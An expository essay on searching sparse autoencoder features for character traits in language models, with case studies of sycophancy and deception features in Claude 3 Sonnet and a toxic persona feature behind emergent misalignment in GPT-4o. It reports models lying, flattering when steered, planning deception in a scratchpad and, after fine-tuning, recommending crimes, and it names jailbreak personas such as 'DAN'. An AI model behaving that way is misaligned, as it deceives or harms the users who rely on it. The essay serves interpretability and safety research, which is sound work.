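# Finding unanticipated character traits in language models by searching sparse autoencoder features

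## What a feature dictionary is and how it is searched for traits

Language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them first to predict large amounts of ordinary text and then to behave like an assistant, and the trained model has something like a character. It may be patient, evasive, or inclined to flatter the user. Developers want only some of these traits. They usually check for traits by asking the model questions and reading its answers, which works well enough for traits that somebody has already thought of.

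A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to offer a way round that limit. It is a small second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large dictionary of recurring components, or features, without anyone specifying them beforehand. Researchers have trained SAEs on several companies' models and searched the dictionaries for signs of traits such as deception, flattery and malice. The main attraction is that someone reading the dictionary might find a trait nobody had thought to measure.

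### Activations and directions

As a model processes a token, each of its layers outputs a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model that Kim, Lee and colleagues studied in *DECODE* (2026), each activation has 3,584 numbers. These numbers contain all the information the layer passes on about the text.

Individual neurons mostly don't stand for single concepts such as sarcasm or French. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this mainly by superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, which specifies how much each neuron's activation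 rises or falls when the concept is present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so concepts interfere little with one another if only a few are present at once.

A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues also suggests that neurons would mix meanings even without this crowding. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common patterns, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two patterns, because it gives better predictions.

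### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here x is the activation, E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

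x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length one and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers, over many millions of activations, to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for each unit of feature strength. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used an equivalent loss on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model.

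A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features. We name the features for convenience, though in a real SAE they are only numbered. The encoder's rows equal the feature directions, the offsets are −4, −4, 0 and 0, and c is zero. The activation is (3, 4, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Row times activation | After offset | Strength |
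|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Insult | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarcasm | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The decoder adds five parts of sarcasm to one part of French and gets (3, 4, 1) back exactly. Three parts of praise, four of insult and one of French would also give (3, 4, 1), so both descriptions have zero reconstruction error and differ only in their penalty. The strengths add up to 6 in the first and 8 in the second, so with λ at 0.1 the losses are 0.6 and 0.8, and training pushes towards "sarcasm in French". Single entries are misleading because the first number is high for both praise and sarcasm.

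The L1 penalty also pushes feature strengths slightly below their proper values. In the toy case, the loss is lowest when the sarcasm strength is 4.95, because lowering the strength that far reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k set to 2, the toy encoder would keep the same two features. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ.

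Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, or never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4 with 40 billion tokens and reduced the share of dead features to 7%.

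Neither loss contains a term for meaning, let alone character. Researchers have found empirically, and rather surprisingly, that features often match something a person can describe.

### What a contrastive direction requires

The older way to get a direction for a trait is to ask for it. One collects activations from text that shows the trait and from text that does not, averages each set, and subtracts:

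v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The result is a contrastive direction. Methods for finding one differ mostly in how much data they use. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one well-known method subtracts a single pair of prompts, another averages the differences over many pairs, and a third works on the model's attention heads, which are components of a layer.

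In the toy space, suppose two sarcastic French replies have activations (3, 4, 1) and (6, 8, 1), and two plain French replies both have (0, 0, 1). The difference of means is (4.5, 6, 0), which is the sarcasm direction at 7.5 times its length, because the French component cancels out. If the plain replies had been in English, at (0, 0, 0), the difference would have been (4.5, 6, 1), and the "sarcasm" direction would have included some French. The method takes little computation and often works well, but its quality depends on how well the two sets are matched on everything except the trait.

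It also depends on someone having named the trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) takes a typical approach. For each of seven traits, it lists instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that elicit its opposite, and 20 questions likely to bring the trait out. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They drew up 275 roles with the help of a frontier model, wrote five system prompts for each role and a shared set of 240 questions, generated 1,200 replies per role, and had another model judge whether each reply was in character. They repeated this with 240 traits.

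A researcher can train an SAE with just the model and a large body of text, without any of this. The contrast is real but can be overstated. When Lu and colleagues looked for the main line of variation among their hundreds of role directions, they found an axis running from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones. No such axis was on their list, so a long enough list can lead to something it doesn't name. Researchers also choose the text used to train an SAE. Templeton and colleagues, for example, included no conversations in the format that Claude's users see.

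### From texts to a ranked list

A trained dictionary consists of millions of numbered directions, called features. To find a trait, researchers choose texts, record which features are active on them, rank and label those features, pick out the ones that look relevant, steer the model with them, and then check how the model behaves without steering. The dictionary is learned without supervision, but researchers' expectations shape parts of the search, so it helps to notice which parts.

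Researchers' assumptions enter the search as soon as they choose the texts. Templeton and colleagues write that they mainly used prompts aimed at the concept of interest. Sometimes they had Claude write a range of prompts on a theme, such as AIs pretending to be good. In a more open search, they asked the model four questions about itself, including "What is it like to be you?", and used a question about the weather as a control. This choice of questions presupposes an interest in the model's picture of itself but no particular answer. Even so, the search cannot find a feature that is inactive on all four questions, even if that feature would reveal a trait on other texts.

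To record feature strengths, a researcher runs the texts through the model, runs the resulting activations through the SAE's encoder, and saves the output. The only choice left is which tokens to look at, because the layer was fixed when the SAE was trained. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

The rule used to rank features greatly affects which ones a search finds. In the search with questions about the model, Templeton and colleagues removed features that were also active on the weather question, then ranked the rest by how strongly they were active. Elsewhere they kept only features active on every prompt in a set, or looked at the nearest neighbours of a feature they already found interesting. They also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how far each one pushes the model towards one next word rather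 than another. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was the 70th strongest but had one of the five largest effects on the answer. Three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the top ten by attribution. But computing attribution requires naming two candidate answers, so researchers must already have an idea of which behaviour they are looking for.

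### How features get their labels

People can't read the texts behind a million features, so a language model is used to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a standard pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked for a description, which became the feature's label. This cost about $200 per million features. Other methods add counterexamples. For instance, the prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has ten passages where the feature is active and ten where it is not.

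A language model then grades the labels. In the test Paulo and colleagues call detection, the model uses a label to predict which of a set of new passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69.

A label is still a guess from a sample of passages, and it depends on which passages are sampled. Labels written only from the passages that activated a feature most strongly were precise but didn't cover weaker activations, while labels written from the full range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Passages in this pipeline were 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect it to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. This is a concern when looking for character traits, because a habit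 such as gradually giving way to a user may not be visible in 32 tokens. They also found features that are hard to describe from the input but easy to describe by their effect on the output, such as one that makes the model produce words related to reputation.

Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that was actually active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Gao and colleagues describe an older case in which a component was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every instance of "stop" still received a high score. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a feature that looks clear on its top passages may stop being active when someone rewords the text.

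Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers examine a 16,384-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B for about two hours each. Each researcher judged around a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. An estimated 45% to 51% of the features had a label that fitted, and most of the others had no coherent pattern to label. These shares are rough because the classifier was not very accurate. When Kim and colleagues relied on automatic scores alone, 58% of the incoherent features in a reference set of 233 passed as well explained. This seems to me more troubling for a search, because someone who searches labels by keyword will find many that sound meaningful but don't describe a coherent pattern.

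Expectations can again influence the result when a person checks the label. One of the three researchers tended to read the suggested descriptions before the passages. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The researcher found few matches and rejected the label, but later noticed the pattern in phrases like "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features. The other two researchers read the passages first and didn't have this problem.

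### From a label to a trait

Someone then has to decide which labelled features matter, and expectations probably have the most influence at this step. Most of a dictionary is about things other than character. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 features of a Google model and found that a large share were devoted to programming and code. Templeton and colleagues' questions about the model yielded a list of twelve features, which included ghosts and souls, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, being trapped or confined, giving a cheerful but insincere reply to "how are you?", quotation marks, words of negation, and employees doing their job in a service role. Their summary mentions the robots, ghosts and entrapment but leaves out the service work, which is arguably the most accurate description of a chatbot on the list.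 I do not think this was unreasonable, but a reader with other interests would have described the model's character differently.

Up to this point the evidence is correlational. Steering tests for cause. In the simplest form one adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model writes:

x ← x + αv

The same formula works for an SAE feature and a contrastive direction, so the two can be compared. Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, in which they held a feature's strength at a fixed value, often five or ten times the highest they had observed. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude identified itself as the bridge. When they clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants to minus two times its maximum, Claude answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person there to help.

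The effects of steering a feature are an independent check on its label because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAE training makes no use of a feature's effects on the output. This check needs controls. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a model, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each direction with random ones of the same length. The strength of the steering also matters. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum activation, Claude produced racist abuse mixed with self-reproach, but they add that this does not mean the model would say such things in normal operation. Steering shows what a direction can make a model do, but it can't establish by itself that the model has a trait, because a trait has to appear without steering.

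The last step is to look for the trait in the model's ordinary behaviour. Templeton and colleagues did not take this step in their search, which used questions about the model, and they caution that a feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is explaining that it is harmless. Researchers who do take this step no longer need the dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that once a concept has been described in words, researchers can look for it directly in the data, which will expose an unreliable feature. Researchers' expectations are harmless at this step because they serve as predictions that can fail.

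### Four degrees of not knowing

Templeton and colleagues say that an unsupervised method can uncover abstractions they "may not have predicted in advance", and Peng and colleagues' main argument for SAEs is that they can discover unknown concepts. "Unknown" can mean several things. Peng and colleagues use it to mean that the researcher could not have specified which concept answers the question. The concept may still be familiar. Everybody knows what surprise is, but not everybody knows that it predicts clicks on a headline. This definition is sensible, but it requires much less than finding a trait nobody had thought of. We can distinguish four situations.

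| Situation | What the searchers had beforehand | What a successful search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trait searched for by name | The trait, and usually texts that show it | A direction for it inside the model |
| Unexplained behaviour | A behaviour they had seen, without its internal cause | A candidate cause |
| Planted trait | Word that experimenters had trained something in, but not what | The identity of the trait, which the experimenters can confirm |
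| Trait nobody had listed | No name, no sighting and nobody who knew the answer | The trait itself |

Only the last row matches the strong claim for dictionaries. Of the situations that researchers can set up on purpose, the planted trait comes closest, and the results can be checked against the trait that was planted. But this test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The searchers know that there is something to find, which is usually a large part of the difficulty, and another person has already imagined the trait they are looking for. The rows can also overlap, as when a search for one trait by name turns up an unexpected neighbouring trait.

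Evaluating a find requires establishing what the searchers knew before they searched the dictionary, based on their prompts and ranking rule as well as their stated aims. It also requires identifying what the search added, which may be a name, a cause, or only a second observation of something already established. Finally, it requires considering whether another method found the same trait, or would have.

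The last question, whether finding the trait required the dictionary, is the hardest to answer fairly. Once a trait has a name, anyone can write contrasting examples and subtract their mean activations to get a direction for it, or write a questionnaire that brings it out, so in hindsight almost no trait seems to have needed a dictionary. The answer depends on whether people without the dictionary would have thought to look for the trait. The best evidence comes from cases where a separate group, working on the same model by other means, did look for it.

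## Sycophancy and deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The claim that large dictionaries contain features for character traits comes mainly from Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), an earlier dictionary for a toy model had features for things like DNA sequences and surnames in citations. Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in commercial use. Their three dictionaries, the largest with 34 million features, included features for flattery, lying, secrecy and seizing power.

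### What the features respond to

Templeton and colleagues present three features under the heading of sycophancy. The best known, number 847723 in the 1-million-feature dictionary, activates on sycophantic praise. The passages that activate it most include "Your wisdom is unquestionable" and a toast to the Emperor Nero. Another, nicknamed "yeah, me too", activates when someone claims to share another person's experience, as in "I have braces, too". The third activates on sarcastic praise, such as telling people that their brains are so big they stick out of their ears.

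These features are loosely related. Anthropic uses "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear rather than the truth. Someone who mentions their own braces is not obviously doing that, and sarcastic praise is closer to an insult. In a longer list of safety-relevant features, Templeton and colleagues put the empathy feature under deception and social manipulation, and the sarcasm feature under bias and misinformation. They chose these headings themselves, and the same features would fit under several.

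Features in the deception group often have names that are more sinister than the texts that activate them. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that has been cooperating becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. The feature with that name is active on passages about platforms that introduce adverts once they dominate a market, and about prosecutors who go back on their word. Its label in the longer list, "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", is less dramatic and probably more accurate. The feature for influence and manipulation is active on advice about staying on your boss's radar. The feature for biding time and hiding strength is active on dialogue about waiting for revenge, and a secrecy feature is active on talk of black ops and of giving to a synagogue under a pseudonym. For power-seeking, the list includes "Expressions of desire to seize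 power" and "Villainous plots to take over the world".

Nearly all of these passages describe people, as expected, because the training text for the dictionaries contained no conversations between Claude and its users. The passages show that Claude's activations distinguish flattery and betrayal from other subjects when it reads about them.

### What clamping did

The steering experiments are the main evidence that the features also affect what Claude writes. In one, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked for an opinion. Without steering, Claude replied that the saying went back at least to the 1800s. When Templeton and colleagues held the sycophantic praise feature at five times its highest observed strength, Claude called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius". With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude used a scratchpad,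 where it reasons before answering, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

These results would be hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with flattery or secrecy. But the unsteered reply about the roses is evidence of honesty, because Claude corrected a user who wanted praise. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to push features beyond the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally acts alongside related ones, whereas steering changes it alone. They also applied the change at every token, including those in the user's message, so the praise feature may have altered how Claude read the question as well as how it answered.

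In the case study on deception, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said that it had, though a transformer like Claude cannot do this on request. The researchers looked at the features active immediately before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which is most active on passages about people who are torn. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

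The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that Claude was conflicted about lying. The conflict feature was already active before the false reply but did not prevent it at its ordinary strength, and a feature with a quite different label also corrected the reply. A better test would have compared the feature's strength before false and truthful replies to similar requests, and switched it off to see whether anything changed. The falsehood was also rather mild. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024) that going along with such a request seemed to be what Claude should do, though he concedes that the reply was dishonest in the sense of playing along with a social fiction.

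### How the researchers found them

Whether any of this counts as discovering an unanticipated trait depends on how the search began. Templeton and colleagues relied mainly on prompts aimed at a particular concept. Labels written by Claude let them quickly see what the active features were about, but their account of the search does not mention searching the labels by keyword. It is fairly clear how they found several of the features.

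| Feature | How the researchers reached it | What they had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, secrecy, self-improving AI | One or two example texts for the concept, sometimes with contrasting texts | The concept |
| Unsafe code | A classifier trained on the features of secure and vulnerable code | The concept and sorted examples |
| General harm | Attribution on Claude's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine | An observed refusal |
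| Internal conflict | Inspection of the features active just before a false reply | An observed falsehood |
| Ghosts, entrapment, service work | Open questions to Claude about itself | An interest in its picture of itself |

The first row is based on a remark in the appendix. For a comparison with another method, the researchers chose seven features that they could find quickly with one or two positive and negative examples, and they mostly reused the examples that had first led them to the features. Sycophancy and secrecy were among the seven. There is no such record for treacherous turns, biding time or manipulation, but the prompts about AIs pretending to be good show that the researchers had this kind of behaviour in mind.

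The researchers therefore searched for sycophancy and secrecy by name. Anthropic had already studied sycophancy as a behaviour, and the search found a direction for one form of it inside Claude. The treacherous-turn group was most likely found the same way. For the internal-conflict feature, the researchers instead started with an unexplained behaviour and found a candidate cause. They give this feature as an example of something they might not have predicted. They had chosen the prompt because it reliably produced untruthful replies, so the surprise was the proposed explanation rather than the behaviour.

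The open questions came closest to a search for a trait nobody had listed, but the researchers did not check whether the results held in Claude's ordinary behaviour.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique from June 2024, counted 22 features that the longer list takes from the smallest dictionary and found related entries from the largest dictionary for only seven. The author took this as a sign that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the list should not be read as exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the large dictionary held counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The author then asked how the researchers had found the features. Targeted prompts could explain much of the mismatch, because a list built by looking for particular concepts can leave out related features that the dictionary contains. The tendency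 of rarer concepts to need larger dictionaries would not explain why entries disappear as the dictionary grows.

Tests on the same seven features give a first answer to whether contrastive directions would have worked as well. Templeton and colleagues built these directions from the last token of each positive and negative example and tuned the steering strength by hand. The directions worked about as well as the features for gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including sycophancy and secrecy, only the features steered Claude usefully.

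This is limited evidence in the dictionary's favour, because all seven cases were ones in which feature steering had already succeeded, and a difference between one or two pairs of texts will contain a lot besides the trait. The researchers say that contrastive directions built from more examples might be as good or better. Their result does show that a dictionary is convenient when examples are scarce, since a couple can be enough to pick out a usable direction but too few to build one.

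### From representing a trait to having it

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they say that the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. In its announcement, Anthropic similarly says that the sycophantic praise feature means Claude could be sycophantic, but not that it will be.

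The caution follows from how evidence works. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model is disposed to deceive. Finding a deception feature changes the odds according to

odds after = odds before × P(feature | deceptive model) / P(feature | honest model)

Mowshowitz argues that any model that predicts human text well must have deception features, because people constantly deceive one another and write about it. An honest model needs the concept too, for example to recognise scams. The probability of finding such a feature is therefore close to one whether the model is honest or deceptive, so finding one is almost no evidence about the model's character, even if the feature is labelled accurately.

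*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, describing the sycophancy feature as active when the model is being sycophantic. That would be much better evidence if it were established. The paper also notes that some features may encode something about the model's own state, such as its uncertainty, rather than a concept in the text. But the published passages for the sycophantic praise feature are other people's flattery, and in the roses example Claude flattered the user only because the researchers had forced the feature on.

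It would help to record when the feature is active during the model's own unsteered replies. Suppose it is active in 60% of the replies in which the model lies and 10% of its truthful replies. Seeing the feature active would then multiply the odds of a lie by six. But to get those percentages, someone has to sort a set of replies into lies and truths without relying on the feature. The feature can then help monitor replies that nobody has checked, but the first demonstration that the model lies comes from its behaviour.

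A monitor also needs a threshold for how strongly a feature must activate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that even the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. The label fits only the strong activations, which the author estimates are less than a tenth of the total. A weakly active deception feature could likewise have little to do with deception.

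Steering can also provide evidence when it turns a feature down. If the model's ordinary lies then become less frequent, the feature probably helps cause them. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, both observed and suppressed features in other models. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the Fascist team, gave the model that role, and had the other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

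They then checked automatically labelled features in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than a hundred features related to deception. Turning these features down as far as the tool allowed did not stop the model from lying about its team, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

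The study is small, with two to thirty trials per model, and this kind of game calls for lying, so it isn't strong evidence of a dishonest character. It also doesn't concern Claude. It does test whether a feature's label predicts its role in behaviour, and for most of the features it didn't. Either the labels were wrong, or the features represented deception as a subject and played little part in deceiving. The exception was secrecy, and clamping a secrecy feature also made Claude plan a lie. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that searching for features active during actual lies could turn up different ones from searching with texts about lying.

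In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared the strengths of all features, regardless of their labels, on 149 prompts about insider trading. The patterns separated prompts that led to illegal trades from those that led to refusals. The features that differed most represented things like securities regulation and quantity fields in structured data, which looks more like a difference in wording or subject than in honesty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with ordinary activations for detecting deception at a single layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B, and found no clear overall improvement from using SAE features.

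Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet, gave further evidence that a feature's label may not predict its effects. It used standard tests to measure the effects of 29 features related to social bias and politics. Claude remained about as capable as before at steering strengths between −5 and 5 on the paper's scale. Within that range, a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10%, but age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers on immigration more than the feature for concerns about immigration did. The researchers had identified features by the texts that activated them, and concluded that there was no inherent reason for a feature's effects to match those texts.

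In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. The classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Unlike the discovery of a feature, these figures are evidence that the model has a trait, and they show where it is strongest. Anthropic obtained them without a dictionary of features. It then concentrated further training on relationship guidance, because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

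Templeton and colleagues said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Anthropic has since searched features in later Claude models before release, but much of what the 2024 study left for later research was a list of questions about when features are active. One was whether a dictionary could reveal that further training had made undesirable behaviour more likely. Researchers who take up that question have a change in the model's behaviour to explain, which the sycophancy search lacked.

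## The toxic persona feature behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Models trained this way wrote insecure code, but they also sometimes fantasised about ruling the world or chose Hitler as a dinner guest when asked about things unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly malicious behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

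Insecure code looks careless rather than evil, so it was unclear why training on it should have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in a dictionary of GPT-4o's features. The OpenAI group first checked that the effect wasn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. One subtly wrong answer tells a person who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin beforehand. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model malicious in general, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work,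 describes a model trained on bad car advice. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they were. The misalignment score is the percentage graded 4 or 5. Wanting more power doesn't count as misaligned by itself, but wanting it in order to harm people does. The researchers replaced any answers that the grader marked as refusals or as garbled, off-topic or absurd with new samples.

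Before the search began, the researchers had seen the behaviour, could produce it at will and had a test for it. They had not explained it, and the most they could learn from the dictionary was its cause.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

The method is a form of model diffing, which compares a model's features before and after training to find what changed. Wang and colleagues used one SAE for both versions. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has had no assistant training, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining-style text. The SAE has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any token. The researchers chose the base model because they guessed that whatever makes the bad behaviour spread was already there before the model learned to chat.

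They then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions and calculated for each feature

Δ = (mean strength after fine-tuning) − (mean strength before fine-tuning)

The means cover all tokens except those in the system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Wang and colleagues averaged Δ over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and ranked the features by the result. Each feature's number is its place in this ranking, so #10 has the tenth-largest increase. They report that using a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

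The researchers then tested the causal effect of the 1,000 features that had risen most, about one in 2,100. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature at a fixed strength and graded its answers. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they then adjusted the strength separately, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. They identified the ten features that caused the most misalignment under this limit. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models also reduced the bad behaviour.

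| Feature | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| #340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about pop culture |
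| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something serious |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

The table includes none of the nine features that rose most, but it does include one that ranked 573rd. The size of the change was therefore a poor guide to which features mattered. The dictionary supplied a manageable list of candidates, and the researchers selected from it mainly by steering, which they could do only because they already had a grader for misalignment.

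### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. The texts that activate it most are mainly quotations from morally dubious people. In OpenAI's examples, a German fighter pilot laughs about shooting up a crowded market square, a character in a Harry Potter story schemes to trap Harry into marriage, and another character boasts of a foolproof system for seducing women. In chat data, the feature activates most on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Steering GPT-4o with the feature makes it answer like a comically evil villain.

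The feature seems to track who is speaking rather than any particular words. Its strongest activations are often on tokens with no obvious connection to toxicity, and Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten features reflect properties shared by long stretches of a document. An automatic labeller shown 32-token passages, as in the standard pipeline described earlier, could easily have missed this.

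Several of the other features relate to sarcasm, and Wang and colleagues call the first three of these sarcastic personas. Their directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but they differ, and so do their effects. Steering with #10 makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with #31 causes factual errors. Feature #55 produces absurd answers most readily, and it is more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also give more absurd answers. The understatement feature is more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. However, no fine-tuned model showed the same pattern of bad behaviour as any one feature.

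Negative steering with #10 reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but not that caused by training on bad legal advice. Answers steered towards misalignment were sometimes incoherent or broke off abruptly, which is a reason not to assume that a steered model behaves just like a fine-tuned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad car advice strengthens a villain because the base model learned many characters from its text, and a bad character is a convenient way to predict bad advice. They tested this by steering the original model with #10 and measuring its loss on the training sets, which fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice therefore directly favors activating this feature, and the character's other habits come with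 it. This is better evidence for the persona explanation than the feature's label, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the passages.

Evidence for the persona explanation also came from outside the dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for bad advice or insecure code. It too became misaligned, and one of the researchers found plans in its reasoning to answer as a "bad boy" persona. The reasoning of other misaligned models mentioned "AntiGPT" and "DAN", characters from well-known jailbreaks. Reading the reasoning alone could therefore have suggested the persona explanation. However, GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, and reading doesn't provide a direction to steer with or a number to monitor. Soligo and colleagues found a direction with a similar effect in a different model by subtracting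 mean activations.

### Early warnings

The change in feature #10 after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in every area of advice, even using only one question. The researchers had chosen the feature partly because it rose in nine of the misaligned models, which makes this result a little less impressive. But the feature also separated the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking. The misalignment score defined which models counted as misaligned, so perfect separation only shows that the feature can match an existing test.

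Feature #10 can reveal bad training data that the misalignment test misses. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. Feature #10 was already clearly higher when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The sarcasm features were less useful for spotting bad data.

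A score of zero does not rule out misalignment. If a grader finds no misaligned answers among 300, for instance, the true rate could still be about 1%, so a larger sample might also have given a warning. A more specific test could have helped too. When Wang and colleagues tracked a wider range of behaviours in the code mixtures, the rate of vulnerable code was the first to rise above its baseline. Measuring the feature has the advantage of needing only a few prompts and no grading, and its rise at 5% seems to reflect a change that the main test missed.

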